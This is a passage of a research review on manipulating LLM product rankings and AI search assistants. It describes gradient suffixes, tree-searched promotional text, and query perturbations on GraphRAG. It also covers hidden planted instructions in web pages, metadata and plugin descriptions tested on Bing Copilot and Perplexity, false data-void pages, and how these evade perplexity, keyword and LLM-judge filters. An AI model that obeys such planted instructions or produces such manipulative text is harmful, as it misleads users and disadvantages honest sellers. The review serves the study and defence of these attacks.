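Moving RAF's suffixes to another small open model weakened their effect by at most about half a place in the ranking. If Xing and colleagues kept their own prompt in these tests, as their description suggests, the suffixes kept much more of their effect with a new model than with the new prompt in GEO-BENCH. The effect disappeared on GPT-5.1, and Xing and colleagues say they don't claim RAF reliably compromises closed models.

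The faulty Llama-2 chat format in the released StealthRank code doesn't explain why StealthRank did badly. Nimase and colleagues ran the code once unchanged and once with the correct format, and the suffixes scored 0.05 with the faulty format and 0.031 with the correct one. The rest of the prompt mismatch, in the wording of the instructions or the form of the list, could still explain the poor result, as could a weakness in the search itself.

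The methods also differed in how much text they could add or change. StealthRank adds a 30-token suffix, while tree search can add up to 60 words and a rewrite can change the whole description. Xing and colleagues found that longer optimised suffixes generally work better, so some of the advantage of tree search and rewriting may come from length.

GEO-BENCH doesn't include a gradient attack on its own ranking prompt, the test that would settle the question. If suffixes from such an attack gained much more than 0.179, access to the weights would be valuable to anyone who also knew the prompt. If the gain stayed near 0.03, the token search would be the cause of the weak result.

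Access to the weights can't weaken the best possible attack, because an attacker who has the weights and the prompt can run tree search on their own computer as often as they like. The benchmark therefore compares particular search methods, not the strongest attack possible at each level of access.

The comparison is fairly realistic, though, for a seller who doesn't know the shop's prompt. The rewriting was also done without knowledge of the prompt, and six of the ten styles still gained more than any of the gradient attacks. Text that makes an item sound better under most prompts seems more useful to such a seller than text fitted closely to one prompt.

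### Counting each target equally

Ragroll has 399 of the 729 targets but counts for only one fifth of the main score. If every target counts equally, Ragroll's share rises to 55% and RAF's gain rises from 0.026 to 0.097. The other values in the second column can be calculated from the differences that Nimase and colleagues report.

| Method | Datasets count equally | Targets count equally |
|---|---|---|
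| RAF | 0.026 | 0.097 |
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 0.072 |
| Suffix written in one call | 0.053 | 0.073 |
| Best rewriting style | 0.125 | 0.202 |
| Tree search | 0.179 | 0.268 |

RAF gained 0.18 on Ragroll, about as much as most of the effective rewriting styles did there. It gained 0.02 on STSData and RewriteToRank, and slightly lowered the target in the ranking on the other two datasets. The equal-dataset score weights every dataset the same, so the 40 targets in LLM Rank Optimizer, one of the two datasets where RAF lowered the target, count as much as the 399 in Ragroll.

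Weighting datasets equally is better for judging how a method will do on an unfamiliar kind of list, although the STSData average rests on only three lists and the LLM Rank Optimizer average on four. Weighting targets equally gives a steadier average, but one that mostly reflects Ragroll. Tree search and content improvement perform best under both weightings. A one-call suffix beats RAF, a gradient attack, by 0.027 when datasets count equally, but loses to it by 0.024 when targets do. Both differences are statistically significant.

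### The same texts with two evaluation scripts

The evaluation script has an even larger effect. Nimase and colleagues used two scripts to score the same texts from the unchanged StealthRank code. The NRG was 0.25 with one and 0.05 with the other.

An evaluation script contains many decisions that papers rarely discuss, such as how to shuffle the list, how to find the target's name in the answer and how to count a missing item. Even the choice between a mean and a median matters. Suppose a product ranks sixth in all ten orders of the list before an edit. After the edit, it ranks first in four orders and sixth in the other six. Its mean rank has improved from 6 to 4, but its median rank is still 6, so a script that uses the median records no gain.

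An earlier version of the benchmark paper shows how much such decisions can change the conclusions. It used only Llama-3.1-8B as the ranker and described the target as the first item in each list. Averaged over the datasets, NRG was 0.53 for tree search and 0.12 for the one-call suffix. Two gradient attacks, STS and StealthRank, scored well above the one-call suffix, at 0.34 and 0.25. On STSData, STS scored 0.60, compared with 0.013 in the current version.

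Several things changed between the versions, so the drop has no single known cause. Tree search and the strongest rewriting styles averaged higher than all the gradient attacks in both versions, so that result is more trustworthy than the order of the weaker methods.

### RAF's own results and the benchmark's

The RAF study offers a direct comparison, because it used the same three STSData catalogues and the same ranker. Xing and colleagues reported an average rank of 3.69 over the three. Measured against their expected rank of 5.5, this gives

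NRG ≈ (5.5 − 3.69) / (10 − 1) = 0.20

The benchmark reports 0.02 for RAF on these products, a tenth of the other study's figure. Both studies shuffled the lists and ranked each one ten times, so a fixed position for the target can't explain the difference.

The conversion is rough because the 5.5 was calculated, not measured. Xing and colleagues also used mean ranks, while the benchmark uses medians. The prompt is probably the larger difference, since it matched the search in the RAF study but not in the benchmark.

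But the prompt mismatch can't fully explain RAF's low score on these products. Tree search used the benchmark's prompt throughout and still gained only 0.05 on STSData. Under this prompt, added text seems to rarely change how Llama-3.1-8B ranks the 30 products, so the low score is weak evidence about RAF in particular.

Xiyang Hu is the last author of the StealthRank, RAF and GEO-BENCH papers, and Yue Zhao co-wrote StealthRank and GEO-BENCH. The researchers were therefore well placed to run the code as intended, and they reported weak results for their own methods. The shared authorship also means that the benchmark isn't an independent replication.

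### Other rankers and other writers

Nimase and colleagues also tested the finished texts on other rankers. Tree search had used feedback only from Llama-3.1-8B, so its results on Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B show how well its texts transfer to other models under the same prompt.

| Text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, Llama-3.1-8B as writer | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.187 |
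| Tree search, Qwen2.5-14B as writer | 0.177 | 0.142 | 0.181 |
| One-call suffix by Llama-3.1-8B | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| One-call suffix by Qwen2.5-14B | 0.051 | 0.077 | 0.054 |
| One-call suffix by GPT-4o-mini | 0.042 | 0.064 | 0.065 |
| One-call suffix by Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.017 | 0.027 | 0.026 |
| Content improvement by GPT-4o-mini | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.279 |

Tree search guided by Llama-3.1-8B produced texts that kept at least four fifths of their effect on Qwen2.5-14B and worked slightly better on Mistral-7B than on Llama-3.1-8B itself. The texts evidently don't depend on quirks of Llama-3.1-8B, so an attacker could run the search on a small open model and use the result against other models, at least when the prompt stays the same.

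On Mistral-7B, however, content improvement beat tree search without using any feedback, gaining 0.279, or about two and a half places in a list of ten. This result is less certain because Mistral-7B leaves items out of its lists more often than the other rankers do, in up to 9.5% of cases depending on the method. On Qwen2.5-14B, adding quotations or citations gained 0.14, close to the 0.160 for tree search. Tree search's lead on Llama-3.1-8B therefore comes partly from testing its texts on that model.

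Increasing the writer's size from 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters tripled the gain from a one-call suffix on Llama-3.1-8B, but the two more capable writers did no better on that model. Feedback made a larger difference than the choice of writer. With Llama-3.1-8B as the writer in both cases, the gain was 0.053 after one call and 0.179 after the search.

### Perplexity, keyword and judge filters

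A high rank is of little use to an attacker if the operator removes the text. Nimase and colleagues tested three simple ways to detect an edit.

The perplexity ratio divides the perplexity of the edited text by that of the original. A value of 1 means the edit made the text no less natural, according to a language model. STS had a ratio of about 9, and StealthRank ranged from 3.0 to 5.5 depending on the dataset. RAF ranged from 1.0 to 2.5, so a perplexity filter would miss many of its texts. Tree search ranged from 0.5 to 1.04. Added text often lowers perplexity, perhaps because it is ordinary advertising prose and repeats details from the description.

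A perplexity filter is therefore useful only against the gradient attacks, which were the weakest. An operator also needs the original text to calculate the ratio, and a new product has no earlier description to use for this.

The keyword filter flags any text that contains one of 24 words or 54 phrases, such as "best" or "top choice". It caught 74% of the texts from content improvement, 54% from StealthRank, 44% from tree search and 3% from STS. It also flagged 5.6% of the unedited descriptions on average, and 20% in C-SEO Bench, where news and debate articles use these words for ordinary reasons.

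The judge is a language model that reads one description and decides whether it tries to manipulate a ranking system. Its score is the probability of answering yes rather than no. Nimase and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the scores separate edited texts from originals. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen edited text scores higher than a randomly chosen original, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The judge's AUROC was 0.98 for added quotations, 0.96 for statistics and 0.93 for citations, but only 0.72 for an authoritative tone.

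These high values may partly reflect style. The only honest texts in the benchmark are unedited descriptions, so the judge might flag an honest seller's real customer quotation as readily as an invented one.

The next table shows how much rank gain on Llama-3.1-8B remains after filtering. The judge alone is set to flag about 6% of unedited descriptions. The last column combines the judge with the keyword filter, which together flag about 10% of them.

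| Method | No filter | After the judge | After both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, Qwen2.5-14B as writer | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.081 |
| Tree search, Llama-3.1-8B as writer | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| LLM guidance | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.046 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| One-call suffix | 0.053 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| Citations | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.023 |
| Content improvement | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 |
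| Quotations | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.007 |

The filters catch different texts. The judge removes most of the gain from quotations and citations but little of the gain from content improvement. The keyword filter then removes nearly all of the rest. With both filters, the best rewriting style gains less than a one-call suffix. Tree search with Qwen2.5-14B as the writer keeps almost half its gain, or about 0.7 places in a list of ten.

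Content improvement evades the judge despite an AUROC of 0.91. The AUROC compares texts within each dataset, but the filter applies one threshold to all datasets. The judge gives many unedited STSData descriptions high scores, so the threshold must be high to avoid flagging them, and edited texts from other datasets score below it.

This makes the judge hard to use on unfamiliar products. When Nimase and colleagues set the threshold on four datasets for a false-alarm rate of 5% and applied it to the fifth, the judge flagged an average of 10.4% of unedited descriptions, and 43% in STSData. Even at the 10% setting in the table, a shop with a million honest listings would flag about 100,000 of them and would need a cheap way to review them before removing anything.

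None of the attackers in the benchmark adapted to the filters. The writer in tree search had instructions to avoid some promotional words, but the search received no feedback on whether a filter had caught a text. An attacker who ran similar filters could discard the flagged texts and continue with the rest. A word list is especially easy to adapt to because most promotional words have synonyms. A determined attacker would therefore probably keep more after filtering than the last column shows.

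### GraphRAG-LTM: an attack that gained from gradients

In GEO-BENCH, the prompt and the search method change along with the attacker's access. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared levels of access more directly in *GraphRAG-LTM* and found that attackers with more access did more damage. Unlike all the attacks above, theirs changes the user's query rather than the documents. A seller could not normally carry it out, because shoppers write their own queries.

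The target system answers questions with the help of a knowledge graph. It splits documents into chunks and extracts simple facts from them, each linking two things, such as a film and its director. For each question, a dense retriever finds ten chunks. The system then follows links from these chunks to others and passes up to ten chunks to a language model, which writes the answer.

The attacker replaces up to five words or tokens of the question so that the ten original chunks drop in the retriever's ranking. The new question must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to the old one, according to a separate embedding model. Each replacement has to lower this loss:

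loss = (1/10) · sum over the original chunks still in the top ten of w · (11 − new rank)

The weight w roughly halves with each place in the original ranking. It is 0.50 for the first chunk, 0.25 for the second and 0.0005 for the tenth, so the attack concentrates on the top few chunks. If the first chunk drops to sixth place, its contribution to the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.25.

The study has three levels of access, and each includes the permissions of the one before:

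- Rank feedback. The attacker tries synonyms from a dictionary, submits each new question and reads the ranks.
- Retriever gradients. The attacker replaces the ranks in the loss with a smooth approximation and uses its gradient to choose tokens from the retriever's whole vocabulary.
- Access to the graph. The attacker also deletes 5% of the facts collected for the question, starting with those that connect different documents.

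The table shows averages over three question datasets and three retrievers. Answer F1 measures the word overlap between the system's answer and the correct one, and supporting-fact F1 measures how well the system found the sentences that contain the answer. Both run from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean a more successful attack.

| Attack | Answer F1, Llama-3-8B | Answer F1, Qwen3-8B | Supporting-fact F1, Llama-3-8B |
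|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | 36.4 | 36.6 |
| Rank feedback | 19.8 | 19.7 | 33.2 |
| Retriever gradients | 14.7 | 15.0 | 32.8 |
| Gradients and graph access | 13.9 | 14.1 | 30.9 |

Attacks that used only rank feedback did about two thirds as much damage as gradient-based attacks with Llama-3-8B, and more than three quarters as much with Qwen3-8B. The gradient-based attacks led to worse answers in all 18 combinations of dataset, retriever and language model.

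One likely reason gradients helped here is that the attacker computed them on the retriever under attack, and a dense retriever has no ranking prompt to guess. Conditions were therefore the same in the search and the test, which was not the case for the gradient suffixes in GEO-BENCH. Rank feedback was also unusually informative, because the attacker saw the new ranks of all ten chunks and the retriever gives the same result every time for the same question.

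Deleting facts mattered mainly when the question was also changed. On one dataset, with one retriever, deletion alone lowered supporting-fact F1 from 38.3 to 37.0, and rank feedback alone lowered it to 37.9. Together they lowered it to 31.3. Tang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the graph can lead the system back to relevant chunks after a mild change to the question, and that the deletions remove these routes. Deleting the same number of facts at random had almost no effect on the answers.

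The advantage of gradients is less certain for the ranking itself. With Llama-3-8B, they lowered supporting-fact F1 by an average of only 0.4 points more than rank feedback did. With mxbai, one of the three retrievers, rank feedback lowered this score more than gradients did on two of the datasets, with both language models. Better access to the retriever therefore increased the damage to the answers much more than the damage to the retrieval.

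The difference in allowed replacement words could explain this pattern. The attacker with rank feedback could use only synonyms, while the attacker with gradients could use any token, as long as the question stayed similar enough overall. An out-of-place token may make the question harder for the language model to understand, regardless of which chunks the retriever finds. The study didn't test the language model on the original question with the chunks retrieved for the altered one, so it can't separate the effect of the altered wording from the effect of the retrieved chunks. Letting both attackers choose from the same words would also show more clearly what the gradients contributed.

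## Tests and observations on deployed search systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the ranking prompt and usually chose the competing items. A deployed search product uses its operator's prompt and adds a retrieval stage, software that extracts text from web pages, and perhaps filters against manipulation. A live test can include all of these, but published ones usually bypass at least one.

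### Planted text on pages that Perplexity's model opened

In 2024, Pfrommer and colleagues tested the texts that their tree search had found on GPT-4 Turbo against Sonar Large Online, a model from the search company Perplexity that could open web pages. They put original and altered copies of their product pages on their own server, at random, uninformative addresses. They then gave the model a list of the eight products in a category, with the address of each page, and asked it to recommend them in order.

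Search products often cut pages into pieces and pass only some of them to the model, so Pfrommer and colleagues spread 15 copies of the planted text over each altered page. The promoted products rose by 2.89 places on average, or 54% of the distance to first place. The same method had gained 5 places, or 83% of the distance, on GPT-4 Turbo. The model and the way it received the page both changed between the two tests, so either could explain the smaller gain.

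The test shows that planted text could pass through Perplexity's page reader and still work on a model that was never queried while the text was being optimised. It doesn't cover retrieval, because the researchers wrote the prompt themselves and included the page addresses in it.

Perplexity offered no programming interface to its full search tool, so Pfrommer and colleagues tested the attack by hand, using one blender for which it had already worked well. They gave the tool the addresses of three blender pages in different orders. With the original page, the tool tended not to choose among the three and drew on other websites. With the altered page, it consistently recommended the promoted blender, and two of its answers repeated word for word a sentence that the planted text had told it to use. This is strong evidence that the planted text caused the recommendation. But a single favourable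 example can't give a success rate, and Pfrommer and colleagues call the result anecdotal.

### Invented cameras in Bing Copilot

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested Bing Copilot and Perplexity with the operators' prompts in place. They built 50 web pages about invented cameras, books and news stories. These pages ranked too low for an ordinary search to find, so the requests told the assistant to look on the researchers' website. The operator's search stage still ran, but the request largely determined which pages it returned.

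Nestaas and colleagues wrote the planted instructions by hand and could hide them on the page in tiny white letters. In one test with two comparable cameras, Bing always recommended both when there was no attack. When one camera's page carried an instruction, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other.

This ratio compares the two cameras after the attack and doesn't measure how either one changed. The promoted camera was already at 100%, so the attack must have worked by removing its rival from some answers. If the promoted camera stayed at 100%, the rival fell to 40%.

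Another test compared invented cameras with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended an invented camera in 34.0% of cases without an attack and 59.4% with one, compared with 57.9% for the real cameras. The 34.0% may understate how often Bing would recommend an invented camera if there were no attacks at all. The published example request names three real cameras and four invented ones, which would fit a test where attacks promoted three of the invented cameras but not the fourth. If the 34.0% is the rate for that fourth camera, the other three attacks had already lowered it.

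When the planted text closely matched the wording of the shopper's request, the attacker's camera was the only one in 36% of Bing's answers, compared with 0% to 9% otherwise. A seller who can guess how shoppers phrase their requests therefore has an advantage.

Assistants also choose between plugins, external tools that each come with a written description. Nestaas and colleagues built their own news and flight plugins and connected them to GPT-4 and Claude 3 models. An altered description made a plugin up to 7.2 times as likely to be chosen as a comparable rival, and in some cases raised its selection rate from 0% to over 90%. The descriptions that worked made extreme claims about the plugin or its rivals, including false accusations of serious crimes; ordinary praise wasn't enough.

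### When several sellers attack

Nestaas and colleagues then had four products compete and varied how many of their pages carried an attack. A seller did better by attacking, whatever the others did. But as more sellers attacked, the assistants came to recommend all the products less often than when nobody attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

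The outcome is worse for the sellers than in the earlier example of five blenders, where they all ended up back in their original ranks, because an assistant that answers in prose can recommend fewer products, or none. Claude 3 Opus, used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when its input contained several attacks. A refusal may be better for a shopper than a manipulated recommendation, but every seller loses a chance of a sale.

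Claude 3 Opus behaved similarly with plugins. It normally chose a neutral plugin that claimed to combine several news providers. A single attacking provider could override this preference, but when several attacked, the model went back to the neutral plugin or chose none.

An attack can also be placed on a page unrelated to the product it promotes. In a test with invented news sites, one page told Bing to report only the stories of a particular newspaper. This succeeded in at most 25% of runs, compared with 95% to 100% for direct attacks on product recommendations. In 80% of the successful runs, Bing's answer didn't mention the page with the instruction, so a user couldn't trace the bias and the newspaper could deny involvement.

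### A footnote on a real page

The product tests depended on requests that named the researchers' website. To check that the attack also worked in an ordinary search, Nestaas and colleagues added a footnote to their laboratory's page on the code-sharing site GitHub. The footnote contained an instruction for assistants to describe that page as the only reliable source about the laboratory. They then asked the assistants about the laboratory.

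| Assistant | Runs | Runs that read the page | Runs that repeated the claim | Runs that left out the official website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, default model | 10 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Perplexity with Claude 3 Opus | 10 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Perplexity with GPT-4 Omni | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Bing Copilot | 5 | 5 | 5 | most |

Every run that read the page repeated the claim, although Bing paraphrased it. Claude 3 Opus still cited the official website in five runs, but in four of them it warned users against the site.

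These are the most realistic results in the study, because the operator's search stage chose the page, but there are few of them. A text that works 60% of the time would succeed five times in a row in about 8% of attempts, so the Bing result doesn't establish a success rate near 100%. The query was also easy because few pages discuss one university laboratory, whereas a search for the best camera returns pages from many sellers who have spent years improving their search rankings.

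### Getting retrieved

Even for this easy query, Perplexity read the GitHub page in only 23 of 30 runs. The attack succeeded in all 23, or 77% of all runs.

A page may not need to rank high in ordinary search results to be retrieved. Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing Copilot about popular people, films, recipes, stadiums and news topics, and checked how the pages it read ranked in Bing's ordinary results. In half of the searches, Copilot read at least one page ranked below tenth. A low rank could even help, because the news attack worked best when the page with the instruction was the last one Copilot read.

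The attacker's text can itself keep a page from being retrieved. In the pipeline test by Yin and colleagues, this happened to about 41% of the listings with a planted instruction. Only about a quarter of the listings with suffixes from StealthRank, RAF and STS were lost at this stage, but fewer than 2% ended up among the final three recommendations, so most failed at the ranker. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the suffixes being optimised for the model's final answer and not for the ranking step before it.

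CORE's reasoning and review texts each put the product among the three recommendations in more than 46% of cases, compared with about 15% for the planted instruction. Retrieval helped the reasoning texts, because text that discusses what the shopper asked for matches the query better. Jin and colleagues couldn't have seen this retrieval effect in their experiments, since they sent the models fixed lists from Amazon and ran no live search.

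Page processing is another obstacle. *Confundo* (2026), a study of attacks on systems that answer from retrieved documents, points out that real systems split and reformat documents before indexing them, which can break up the attacker's text. It argues that earlier attacks work only when a document is short enough to escape this step. Pfrommer and colleagues' 15 copies were one way around the problem, but that much repetition is easy to notice unless the attacker also hides it.

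### A hidden pipeline that changes

Nobody outside the company knows exactly how a commercial assistant selects and shortens pages, and the company can change this without notice. Bing Copilot changed during the study by Nestaas and colleagues. Until 11 April 2024, it read one test page per search, and only about 400 characters of that page. Afterwards, it could read several pages per search and thousands of characters from each. The researchers could no longer control which planted texts it read, and the same code stopped giving the same results.

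The results from 2024 are therefore dated, because the models have since been replaced, along with at least part of the systems around them. Microsoft also acknowledged the problem after Nestaas and colleagues reported it in March 2024, and was building additional protections when their paper appeared.

Caville and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their two Claude models saved copies of web pages. Their results are repeatable but don't show whether an altered page would survive a live search. The method also works with only some providers, as they found that OpenAI's and Google's search interfaces don't allow both saving the extracted page text and returning an edited copy as a search result.

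Even with the pages fixed, success varied from run to run. The search put the chosen business first in 62 of 124 trials. Caville and colleagues then tested each of the 62 successful texts in ten new sessions. The business came first again in 93.6% of sessions on Haiku 4.5 and 58.3% on Sonnet 5, where it was missing from the ranked list in another 26.1%. A single screenshot of a successful attack on a live assistant is therefore weak evidence of how often the attack works.

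### False pages on topics nobody else covers

In early 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that didn't exist. In his account, which SoylentNews reposted, he says that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools then repeated the claim to users. The News' *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn* reports that this took less than 24 hours.

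Germain stated false facts in plain writing and didn't need to search for effective wording. Before his article, there was probably nothing on the web about the hot-dog records of technology journalists, so his page had no competition in retrieval or ranking. The test shows that an assistant may rely on a single unsupported page. It is much weaker evidence on whether a seller could overtake established products, and Germain wrote that the trick is harder for some subjects.

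A data void is a topic with little or no reliable coverage. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) describes a more systematic version of the same idea, using 56 invented topics and a web page for each, written by ChatGPT-5.2. As a control, the researchers checked ChatGPT's answers on these topics before introducing any pages, to see whether it would have made the false claims anyway.

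In another test, reported by Southern (2026) in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools already cite. Four tools that search the English-language web cited the concept within a week, but the researchers failed with most of the other topics they tried. A citation is also a weaker result than a higher rank, since an assistant can cite a page without recommending anything on it.

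People rarely publicise failures like these. If 20 people each publish a page that has a 5% chance of changing an assistant's answer, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%, and readers would mostly hear about the successes. Published demonstrations can therefore prove that manipulation is possible, but counting them doesn't give a success rate.

None of these live tests used text optimised with gradients. Germain wrote plain prose, Nestaas and colleagues wrote instructions and exaggerated claims by hand, and *Data-Void Exploits* used pages that a language model generated from a prompt. Pfrommer and colleagues used text from a long search that relied only on the ranker's answers.

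### Instructions found across the web

To count attempted prompt injections, Khodayari (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts for instructions aimed at AI systems. He confirmed about 15,300 instances on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page for every 100,000 addresses.

Only some of these instructions concern ranking. Khodayari found attempts to manipulate reputations, but also text meant to disrupt AI systems, protect a site's content from them or detect automated visitors. The targets included hiring software and customer-support agents as well as search systems. So fewer than 11,700 pages in this sample try to promote a product with planted instructions.

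The count doesn't cover every kind of manipulation, however. A search for instructions to AI systems would have missed Germain's article, which contained none, and would miss a company's list of the best products in its field with its own product at the top. An optimised suffix that reads like ordinary product copy would also be hard to find this way, so the count can't show whether sellers use such suffixes.

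The presence of a planted instruction also doesn't show that it worked. About 70% of the instances were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, such as metadata (descriptive information about the page) and code comments. Whether a model receives this text depends on how the operator extracts it. Of the 110 pages that Caville and colleagues saved through Anthropic's tools, 101 still had metadata and none had code comments. The comments may have been lost in extraction, or the pages may never have had any.

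Metadata that reaches the model can influence it. When Caville and colleagues inserted claims or invented rankings into the saved metadata as plain text, the chosen business came first in 9 of 16 trials. A shopper viewing the page in a browser would have seen no change.

Germain reports more direct signs of commercial use. He reviewed dozens of examples in which AI tools promoted businesses or spread misinformation, apparently because someone had tried to influence them. These examples are more informative than a count of planted texts because they include the assistant's answer, but measuring the effect would also require knowing what the assistant recommended before the page appeared.

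### Google's spam policy and its limits

In May 2026, Google extended its spam rules to cover attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in Google Search. The rules already covered techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems into ranking content highly. Webmasto's *Google arama sonuçlarında yapay zeka temizliğine başladı*, a Turkish news report, compares the old and new rules and names hidden instructions and biased recommendation lists as common tactics. Google can rank an offending page lower or remove it from the index, and retrieval can no longer pass a removed page to the model.

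This penalty acts at the retrieval stage, so it can work even if the ranker remains easy to fool, but Google first has to identify the page. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites a Cornell Tech paper on how difficult it is to enforce such a rule at the source. Nestaas and colleagues had noted one reason for this difficulty two years earlier. Search engines have long encouraged site owners to match their text to what users search for, and the same practice makes a language model more likely to recommend a product. To tell an honest page from a manipulative one, the operator may have to check whether its claims are true.

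The Ukrainian report *AI-чатботи легко обманути* (24tv.ua) states that researchers could still make the system repeat other invented facts after the policy changed. The policy may still have some effect, because a rule can reduce the number of manipulative pages without stopping every new one.

A Google spokesperson told the BBC that the company's ranking systems keep results 99% free of spam. This figure is a poor measure of spam in data voids, because unusual queries barely affect an average over all searches, yet a single false page is most likely to succeed on those queries. OpenAI told the BBC that it takes steps to disrupt and expose covert attempts to influence its tools. Both companies said they warn users about possible mistakes.

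In October 2026, Google also extended its advice to website owners on preventing spam by their users. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More*, reports that the advice now explicitly covers tools for publishing shared pages, generated content and web apps. An attacker who uses such tools on an established site may not have to build up a new site before search systems retrieve the page.
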